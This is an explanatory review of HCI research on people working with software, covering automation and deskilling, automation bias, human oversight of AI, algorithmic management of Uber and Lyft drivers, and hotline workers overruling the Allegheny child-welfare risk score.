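# Working with machines: what HCI research shows about workers, skill and human oversight of AI

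## How HCI came to study work with intelligent machines

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. It draws on computer science, psychology, design and sociology. The related field of computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) studies groups, such as the staff of an office, hospital ward or control room, who do part of their work together through software. Researchers in both fields have studied a series of workplace technologies, from email and video conferencing to GPS in taxis and robots in hospitals. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) concluded that, across these studies, psychological, social and organisational factors shape whether people take up a technology, and new habits and norms develop around it.

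The phrase "working with machines" comes from the title of that paper, which is mainly a study of Uber and Lyft drivers whose work was assigned and judged by software. It is a convenient label, not the name of a formal school, for research on people who work with software that assigns their tasks, advises them or does part of their work. Researchers study how the job changes and what happens to the worker's skill and judgement. Increasingly, they also study what a person needs to oversee a machine well.

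The evidence comes from interviews, observation, records and experiments. Interviews show how workers understand a system and how they get round it, but people's accounts of their own work are partial, so Lee and colleagues checked what drivers told them against passengers' accounts and posts on drivers' forums. Observation picks up things nobody thinks to mention, but it can take months. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), one researcher sat in on university tutors' weekly meetings throughout a three-month lecture period. Records cover far more decisions than anyone could watch, but they seldom show why a person decided as they did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records to compare the decisions of child-welfare hotline workers before and after a risk-scoring tool arrived. An experiment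 is the surest way to show that the machine caused a change, because the researcher gives it to some participants and withholds it from others. But experiments are usually less realistic, since many participants are students doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two.

### Older arguments about automation and skill

Worry about machines and skill is older than either field. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution. In his account, they move craft workers' knowledge into an office or a machine, leaving simple tasks that lower-paid workers can do under closer control. For example, a machinist who once read a drawing and decided how to cut the metal now loads a machine that follows someone else's program. This is usually called deskilling,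 the loss of a worker's skill, or of the need for it, after a machine takes over part of the work. Critics answered that Braverman underestimated workers' resistance and the new skills that machines require.

Braverman's explanation rests on what managers want, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, found in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that workers can lose skills even when nobody intends it. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice, just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone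 called to an emergency has no time to do this. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if managers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, checking its decisions as they happen is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The proposed remedies included a spell of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods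 and at a speed an operator can follow, even if that makes them less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least practice. Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and scattered studies, without measurements of how fast skill fades. A later review of cases, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

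Bainbridge's operators worked with a process whose correct behaviour someone could specify, but much work is less orderly. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the photocopier company Xerox, challenged the idea that people act by carrying out plans. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a book in 1987, described the view then common in cognitive science, that plans come first and prescribe action at any level of detail, and argued instead that plans derive from action in particular circumstances. According to a University of Cologne summary, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman videotaped first-time users of a photocopier with a built-in help system. The software inferred a plan from the actions it could detect, then used that plan to interpret the user's next actions. It could not take a user's puzzled remarks into account. Suchman concluded that no designer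 can fix in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation. Somebody in the workplace therefore always has to fit the procedure to the case at hand, and designers can easily leave this labour out of a system's design.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is more hopeful than Braverman about where computers lead. Zuboff argues that a company can use information technology to automate, replacing human bodies much as nineteenth-century machinery did. But the same technology also turns activities and events into information, which Zuboff called "informating", and workers can learn from that information. The fieldwork covered three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurer and a telecommunications company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. A Los Angeles Times review (1988) described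 a shift from "action-centered" work, which relies on physical cues, to "intellective" work, in which people make sense of data on a screen. Zuboff expected the pursuit of efficiency to push most companies into sharing that sense-making with their employees. The technology doesn't guarantee this, since data about work are just as useful for watching the people who do it.

Some of Zuboff's paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers at all. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, of the engineering company Honeywell, called such neglect of automation disuse, and overreliance on it misuse. They traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches 95 per cent of faults but also sounds in 5 per cent of normal hours. In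 a thousand hours it will sound about fifty times for nothing and once for a real fault, so an operator who stops listening is behaving sensibly. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers are partly responsible for operators' bad habits.

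### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Later researchers split misuse and disuse into narrower patterns. One is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. This leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

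The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

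The aid was still worth having, because it raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89. The students underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94, but they still made errors by relying on it. A low opinion of a machine is evidently poor protection against such errors. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but experts also become complacent about automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments up to that time, reported this and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for attention and that simple practice does not overcome it.

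Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject a machine's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when following it would give better results. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of things like sales or reoffending, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Giving people some control over the algorithm's output reduces the aversion. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is not by itself evidence of aversion. A risk score may leave out something the worker knows, and then the worker is right to override it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

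Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's outputs as routine, without judging them. As long as the machine is right, the results look the same as those of careful checking, and no one can tell from a log of approvals which of the two took place.

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour or output calls for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to appoint someone, train them and give them time; it isn't enough that a person happens to be near the machine. In their example, emergency doctors use software that looks for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist oversees it by auditing the diagnoses and a safety officer does so by tracking its accuracy over time.

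### In the loop and on the loop

Companies and lawmakers often promise "a human in the loop" without distinguishing between different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process could not produce its output without them, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or reverse those outputs.

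At level 5 of a well-known scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in kind. If the person falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

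A person can be in the loop and on the loop at the same time, because each term describes their role in a particular decision. If a car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver objects, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object, though someone may have set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count that as a third way of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, where a person limits in advance what the system may do and revises those limits based on how it behaves.

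The timing of oversight also matters. In real-time (synchronous) oversight, a person can stop an output before it takes effect. In later (asynchronous) review, such as a weekly audit of logs, the output has already taken effect and the reviewer can only change how the system behaves in future. If a company holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them only after a check, Baum and Laux class the check as real-time oversight with a delay, because the decisions have not yet taken effect. Later review can cover many outputs and reveal patterns that no single case would show, but it comes too late for the people those outputs have already affected.

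Baum and Laux claim that oversight always belongs on the loop. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before each decision is part of the decision process, and oversees nothing if the clicking is routine. In ordinary usage, though, a person who reads every output carefully before approving it surely does oversee the system. Baum and Laux can accept this example, because they allow one person to be both operator and overseer. But they worry that someone whose approval keeps the work moving is badly placed to stand back and doubt it. Where nobody else is available, they recommend a separate overseer higher up, or software that shows operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

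They also ask whether the overseer's judgement is still independent of the machine. A doctor who has worked for years with an alarm system in intensive care may come to see danger the way the system's model represents it. The doctor can still override the system, but the independent judgement needed to decide when to do so has weakened. Bainbridge's operators lost their skill by not using it, whereas this doctor can become unable to check the machine despite practising every day.

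### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer therefore needs more than the right position. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name four conditions and hold that an overseer is effective, meaning able to reduce risk reliably, if and only if all four are met.

The overseer must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access. Someone who uses software to translate a letter into a language they cannot read can change any word but does not know which words need changing. Explanations and training can help. It can also help if people make up their minds before they see the machine's answer, because they are then less likely to be swayed by it.

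Knowledge is useless without causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A supermarket attendant has causal power over the self-service tills if she can cancel a wrong charge. If the cancel key doesn't work, or head office reinstates every charge, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Time pressure can have the same effect, since nobody can use a veto that is available for only a split second.

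The third condition, self-control, is the capacity to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. A driver whose car steers itself along an empty motorway at night knows what to look for and has a working brake, but after an hour in which nothing happens, they are no longer paying attention. Sterz and colleagues regard a job too dull for a normal person to stay attentive as a failure of oversight, regardless of the character of the person doing it. If Bainbridge's half-hour limit is roughly right, many monitoring jobs fail this condition from the start.

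Finally, the overseer needs "fitting intentions", meaning a reason to do the job well. A clerk who must write a report for every override but not for an approval will learn to approve. Accountability makes people more attentive, but it can also make them reluctant to depart from the machine's output. Conflicting duties can also weaken these intentions, as when a recruiter has to pick the strongest candidates and guard against the software's unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats a motivating, satisfying job as a way to make fitting intentions more likely.

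Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts from overseeing a university admissions tool. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what an oversight job lacks than for testing whether it works. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The four conditions still matter for blame, because Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the knowledge, causal power and self-control to affect it. An organisation that appoints an overseer without providing for these leaves that person to take the blame for harms they could not have prevented.

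## Uber and Lyft drivers: work assigned and judged by software

A traditional taxi firm has a dispatcher who assigns jobs and a manager who deals with complaints. Uber and Lyft, whose apps match passengers with people driving their own cars, gave most of this work to software, so that a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. The software assigned rides, showed drivers where prices were high, and tracked their star ratings and how many rides they accepted. Lee and colleagues called this use of software to assign, steer and evaluate work algorithmic management.

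For their 2015 study, Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities. They also interviewed 12 passengers and read 128 posts and comments from drivers' forums and 132 official company posts. Company policy barred Uber and Lyft staff from giving interviews, so the study shows how drivers understood the algorithms, which may differ from how the algorithms worked. Nineteen of the 21 drove part time, and on average they had been driving for about five months. Many liked the flexible hours and the conversation, and some did chores at home while waiting for a request.

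### Assigning rides

When a passenger asked for a ride, the app usually offered it to the nearest driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept. The app zoomed in so closely on the pick-up point that drivers who didn't know the area could hardly tell where it was. Drivers could refuse only by letting the time run out, and each refusal lowered their acceptance rate, the share of offered rides they took. If the rate fell too low, the company could deactivate the account, in effect dismissing the driver. Lee and colleagues concluded that the screen, the time limit and the acceptance rate together pushed drivers to accept almost every ride.

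Drivers still refused some rides, often because the assignment made no sense to them. One driver, who watched other cars on the map, received a request from more than ten minutes away when three drivers seemed to be right beside the passenger. The driver blamed a GPS fault and refused. Another driver didn't resent having driven as far as 17 miles to a pick-up, because few others were working and the request had gone to the closest car.

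The driver who suspected a GPS fault may have been wrong. The companies told drivers that the closest car gets the request, but ratings and time logged in also affected who got it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the driver had causal power over the assignment but poor epistemic access, because the driver could not tell an error from a rule that the company had not mentioned.

Every declined or missed request also counted equally against a driver's acceptance rate, whatever the reason. At night, some women drivers refused men who had no profile picture. Drivers avoided passengers whom others had reported on the forums, and sometimes a glitch left them only a few seconds to respond. Some drivers emailed the company to explain, but they often got no reply.

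### Surge maps and star ratings

When demand in an area exceeded the supply of drivers, the software raised the price there and coloured the area on drivers' maps. Drivers kept 80 per cent of the fare, so the companies expected this "surge pricing" to draw them in. More than half of the drivers in the study ignored it. A surge could come and go within seconds, and a driver who reached the area might get no request at all, or one from outside it at the ordinary price. Some drivers thought surge pricing was unfair to passengers, and others drove mainly for social contact. One driver, who had lived in the city for 35 years, preferred to rely on local knowledge. Drivers who had chased a surge and found nothing had some reason to doubt the map, even though ignoring it looks like algorithm aversion.

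Passengers rated each ride from one to five stars. A driver with an average of 4.98 was proud of it, while one below 4.7 might fear losing the job. The ratings encouraged good service, and one driver kept a tray of sweets and let passengers choose the music. But drivers found that passengers also marked them down for traffic jams, GPS errors and surge prices. They suspected passengers of rating them as strictly as they rated films or restaurants, although most passengers interviewed said they were more lenient with drivers. Many drivers concluded that passengers needed educating, and a decade later *Beyond Riding* (2025) presented six game prototypes meant to help passengers understand drivers' working conditions.

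Drivers tended to stop worrying about their average rating once it was comfortably above the level that put their account at risk. This becomes easier with experience, because each new rating changes the average less. One one-star rating in ten rides lowers an otherwise perfect average to 4.6, but one in a hundred lowers it only to 4.96. A bad rating therefore affects new drivers most, and experienced drivers can learn almost nothing about last night's work from their average.

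Later researchers have treated the threat of dismissal as a separate management function. According to *Algorithmic Management*, a 2020 review by Kellogg and colleagues divided the software's management functions into direction, evaluation and discipline. Discipline means replacing some workers and rewarding others.

### Knowledge of the algorithm as a job skill

Since drivers could not choose their rides, they tried to influence which requests reached them. Some switched the app off on the way back from a long trip to avoid requests far from home. Others waited in residential areas in the evening, to drive people to bars rather than collect them drunk. When a promotion guaranteed hourly pay to drivers who stayed online, a driver who wanted a break could park among other drivers' cars and let them get the requests.

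For Uber and Lyft drivers, understanding the algorithm had become part of the job, along with knowing the streets and being pleasant to passengers. One Lyft driver knew that the software searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver had been waiting, and avoided distant requests by switching the app off and on at traffic lights. Drivers who didn't know this blamed faults in the system or thought that higher-rated drivers were getting the best rides. They either refused distant requests, which damaged their acceptance rate, or accepted them and lost money.

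Drivers shared what they knew on online forums. When a new driver with a rating of 4.63 asked how to improve it, she got about 50 comments within two hours. Other drivers suggested from experience that she put a brochure about the service on the back seat and do short daytime trips downtown, and told her that the rating would settle. But when drivers asked why they had received a request from across the city when other cars were closer, the replies were mostly sympathy, because only the company knew the reason. Drivers also joked about the strange shapes on the surge map, which they called "Surgemon". Company staff occasionally answered questions, but newer posts soon buried their replies.

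A driver who also drove a Yellow Cab preferred the taxi firm's system because he could see every waiting request and choose among them. He knew, for example, which neighbourhoods produced airport trips on Thursdays at around four. If he tired of one area on a busy Friday night, he could take a trip elsewhere and work his way back. With Uber and Lyft he could still wait in the right neighbourhood, but he might not get a request from there, so his knowledge was less useful. This resembles the deskilling that Braverman described, because the driver lost control of the planning while the driving stayed the same.

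He is only one driver, and few of the others asked for more control. Lee and colleagues suggest that being free to choose their hours made up for the lack of control, or that they had never used a system that offered more choice. Uber has since introduced Trip Radar, which shows drivers nearby requests and lets them choose the ones they want. Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rideshare Transparency* that the software still makes the match.

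Drivers' know-how is an example of what Jarrahi and Sutherland (2019) called "algorithmic competencies", the skills people need to work well with algorithms, including interpreting and challenging their output. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* (2021) that such skills will increasingly determine how much power people have at work, in ordinary companies as well as on platforms. Managers need these skills too. In a study they cite, recruiters who used AI to find candidates discovered new pools of talent, but they had too little control over the software's criteria and sometimes missed the chance to develop their own search strategies. Ordinary companies often buy their software from outside suppliers, and their managers may then be unable to explain a decision even if they want to.

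A company can also reduce the value of a worker's skills by keeping its rules secret. Jarrahi and colleagues describe secrecy as a way to control workers, and cite a study of delivery workers in Berlin in which hiding how the pay algorithm worked made it harder for the workers to organise.

### Explaining the rules

Lee and colleagues proposed that the app explain why a driver has received a particular request, or let the driver ask. They expected drivers to refuse fewer distant rides if they knew that the assignment was not a mistake. Explaining how the software calculates surge areas might also make drivers trust the map more. They criticised the acceptance rate for penalising refusals that had a good reason, and called building more flexibility into such systems an open challenge. They also wanted forums that would organise drivers' scattered discoveries.

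Companies may not want to disclose their rules, though, because they may regard them as trade secrets and because drivers who understand the rules can exploit them, as the Lyft driver at the traffic lights did. Telling drivers that the search area widens with waiting time could persuade them that a distant request is legitimate, but it could also show them how to avoid such requests.

Years later, drivers still wanted to know more about promotions, fares, routes and how the software allocates rides. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues found this by interviewing nine drivers and using a language model to analyse more than a million comments that Uber and Lyft drivers had posted on Reddit between 2019 and 2022. They recommend that regulators require the companies to publish reports, rather than rely on them to put the information in their apps.

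The EU's Platform Work Directive now requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated what drivers might do with that information. They had AI agents play 500 drivers in Manhattan and told each agent to maximise its own net income. The simulated platform offered idle drivers money to move to another zone. Without an explanation of the rules, the agents refused about 80 per cent of these offers. When they received the rules in plain language, refusals fell to about 25 per cent, much as Lee and colleagues would have expected.

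The effect on the platform's profit depended on how it decided where to send drivers. If it sent them to places where it had just failed to serve passengers, disclosure reduced its profit by 3.7 per cent. If it used a forecast of demand, disclosure did not affect its profit. Wang and Fielbaum also ran simulations in which only some drivers used an AI agent and the rest followed instructions. When the platform sent drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, those with agents took fares from the others. When it used forecasts, drivers with agents mostly carried passengers whom the platform would otherwise have lost. Companies therefore have some reason to fear disclosure, but a better dispatching policy may address the problem without secrecy. Real drivers may respond less strongly than the agents, which considered only income, because the drivers in the 2015 study also cared about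 safety, fairness and good conversation.

### What drivers earn

Drivers who know how the software works can still lose out when the company changes it. Uber once paid its UK drivers a rate based on time and distance, less a fixed commission. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", in which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They used drivers' legal right to see the data companies hold about them to collect records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024.

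How far pay fell depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a ride to dropping the passenger off. By that measure, average hourly pay after inflation fell by 3 per cent, from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a request. With waiting included, pay fell by 14 per cent, from £22.20 to £19.06. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or repairs. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers, and one driver pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once.

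Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company had said. But its median share rose to 29 per cent, because it took a larger cut of expensive trips and lost money on some others. Drivers could not see this because the app no longer showed them what passengers paid and Uber had banned them from asking.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' accumulated knowledge was still useful. They trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay from distance, time of day and other details, then tested them on a later year's trips. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new pattern could be learned, and drivers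 might in time rebuild their knowledge.

These results are less clear than they look. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which is surprising if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. A few wildly wrong predictions can also produce a score of −54. The drivers' earnings are better evidence that experience did not protect them. Of 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, and the two groups did not clearly differ in years of experience.

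Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from that of other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more complaints about Uber than most drivers. American figures show a different trend. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues worked with a union in Colorado to collect records of 76,625 Uber trips from 45 drivers. Uber's share averaged 30 per cent between 2017 and 2024, but it peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021–2022 and had fallen to about 24 per cent by 2024. The average is close to the worldwide 29.3 per cent that Uber reported for the second quarter of 2023, according to *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025). The British and Colorado levels are not directly comparable, because Calacci and colleagues left out trips on which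 Uber lost money.

When the Colorado researchers asked drivers to guess Uber's share, the average answer was 55 per cent. The true figure for those drivers was 33 per cent, which was still more than the 21 per cent they thought would be fair. Union organisers said the data helped them pass a Colorado law requiring platforms to disclose more about pay.

### Why many drivers like the work

Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that most drivers nevertheless like the work or at least think it better than their alternatives. Cameron studied ride-hailing for seven years and worked as a driver for three of them without ever speaking to an Uber employee. A driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions give the driver what Cameron regards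 as a small but real choice, such as whether to accept a ride or move to a busier area.

Cameron (2024), in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, found that some drivers follow the app's suggestions while others try to manipulate it, for example by refusing several rides in a row to raise the surge price. Both groups come to see themselves as skilful, and both stay online, as the company wants. An earlier study by Cameron, also described in Knowledge at Wharton, found that drivers who focus on pleasing passengers tend to get on well with the app because its ratings reward them. Drivers who try to earn as much as possible per hour often keep their own records and come to see the app as an opponent.

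Cameron calls such work a "good bad job" because the things that make it attractive and meaningful also hide serious problems with how the company has organised it. Cameron therefore doesn't treat drivers' enjoyment as proof that the job is good. Cameron recommends that companies let workers appeal and never leave dismissal to an algorithm alone.

Much of the apparent conflict between Cameron and Binns arises because they study different things. Cameron asks how the work feels and why people keep doing it, while Binns and colleagues measure what it pays. A driver can enjoy the job and still earn less per hour than two years ago. Answers also depend on who is asked. Research on delivery couriers published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that those who did not depend entirely on the work were more satisfied with it, partly because their main job protected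 them from unpredictable earnings. Most of the drivers in the 2015 study also worked part-time.

Researchers disagree about why drivers cooperate. Cameron's account draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied how American factory workers in the 1970s came to consent to their own hard work. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that algorithmic management intensifies surveillance and relies on decisions that workers cannot see into, rather than on this kind of consent. One of the British drivers described refusing two rides, getting no more offers for a while, and deciding to accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". To an observer, accepting that ride would look the same as a free choice. Both accounts are probably true of some drivers, and of the same driver at different times.

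Drivers can also feel skilful without earning more through skill. Cameron's drivers felt that they were outwitting the system or using it well, but in the British data the drivers whose pay held up after 2023 had, if anything, accepted slightly more of the rides Uber offered them.

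## Child-welfare hotline workers: when people overrule a risk score

Uber and Lyft drivers knew little about how the software made its decisions, and they risked a penalty if they refused a ride. Child-welfare hotline workers have more authority, at least in principle, because software gives them a risk score and they decide what to do with it. The most studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. People call the county's hotline when they suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. The county can't investigate every family. A child may come to harm if nobody visits, but an investigation can be traumatic and may be a family's first step towards losing a child.

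### From the call to the decision

A call screener asks the caller about the allegation and looks up the family in the county's databases, which hold hundreds of pieces of information, including earlier reports, criminal records and mental-health treatment. This takes about half an hour on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). The screener then runs the tool and sends the report, a recommendation and the score to a supervisor, who decides whether the county will investigate.

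The first version of the tool used two statistical models trained on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool ranked each estimate on a scale from 1 to 20, with about 5 per cent of cases at each step and the riskiest at 20. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which workers see a 15 because one child scores 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, while a second child scores 10 and 3.

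If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label. Only a supervisor could override it, and only by giving written reasons. Nearly 30 per cent of the children in reports that left workers a choice had scores this high. The label makes investigation the default, which moves the supervisor from being in the loop towards being on the loop.

A second version replaced the first in November 2018. It predicted only foster care placement, because the designers had come to see problems with treating a new report as a sign of danger. It did not use public assistance records, and it used the broad type of allegation but not the details. It also had a low-risk label, which made leaving the family alone the default. Most of the decisions researchers have analysed were made with the first version, but the workers they interviewed in 2021 were using the second.

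### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault in how the tool read its databases. Some items came back as zero when they should have been higher, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The scores were later recalculated, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the corrected scores with the ones workers had seen. Researchers could not ethically have set up this test themselves, because it would have meant showing workers false scores about real children.

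The study covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its launch, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

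The workers did not simply follow the label, though. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that had received the label by mistake. The difference is modest, and investigating a mislabelled family was not necessarily an error, because the family might still have been at fairly high risk.

The result is clearer for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent of other cases in that band. Families whose correct score called for the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when their foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. These seem to have been good decisions, because the county went on to offer services to more than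 half of the investigated families in the 11 to 15 band whose scores were too low, but to only 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that band.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, they investigated families with overly high scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. This may be because a worker who finds five earlier reports has specific evidence against a low score, while the records of a family scored too high may contain nothing that stands out. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern in a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When human error made a recommended sentence wrong, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient for violent offenders.

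The results suggest that the score did not stop workers from acting on what they found, but they don't prove that workers recognised the wrong scores as wrong. The fault hid some families' histories from the tool, but workers could still look them up. A worker who ignored the score would therefore also have investigated more of these families.

The screeners did not know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, who say it was fixed in February 2019. A screener who handles one family at a time can easily attribute an odd score to chance. A later review of many decisions is more likely to reveal a broken database query. Screeners' good judgement in individual cases can therefore protect families without leading anyone to fix the fault.

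De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the original records a key reason for the workers' success. The workers also had time to consult these records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. The screen gave no reasons for a score. A list of reasons might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records. The score may also have had less influence because, as Cheng and colleagues report, the screener made a recommendation before running the tool.

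Because the study looks back at past decisions, it cannot show which of these conditions caused the result. Most of the errors were mild, so workers might do worse with a tool that made more serious ones. The "correct" score was the one the tool should have shown, but it was still a prediction and could be wrong about a particular child.

### New and experienced screeners

If workers coped with the fault because they had learned the job without the tool, their successors may do worse, much as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for such a difference among 76 screeners who worked at the hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior screeners who had worked there regularly before and after the tool arrived, 16 were junior screeners who had started afterwards, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

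Less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. At every score, reports that senior screeners handled were more likely to lead to an investigation, even after the researchers controlled for the type of allegation, the children's ages and other recorded details. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain part of this difference. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores.

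This counts against the idea that earlier training was essential, but not decisively, because junior screeners worked alongside senior ones and a supervisor reviewed every recommendation. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed four supervisors who had each been in the post for at least five years, three of whom had done the job without the tool. An office can probably keep using skills its newest members never learned, as long as the people who have them stay. The comparison also cannot show which screeners decided better, because the researchers had no reliable record of which children were in danger.

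### Why workers agree or disagree with a score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline, watching and interviewing nine screeners and the four supervisors. Workers often disagreed with a score because they knew something the tool left out. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had given worrying details about a relative who was visiting. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and the model could count these reports and raise the score. A screener who had spoken to the family could also ask why someone kept making them.

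Most of the workers knew little about how the tool produced its scores. Staff had attended a three-hour introduction before the launch, and the county published technical documents online. But the county deliberately told workers little because it feared they would adjust the information they entered to get the score they wanted. Much like ride-hailing drivers, the workers responded to the secrecy by running their own experiments. They guessed scores in advance as a game, and they ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

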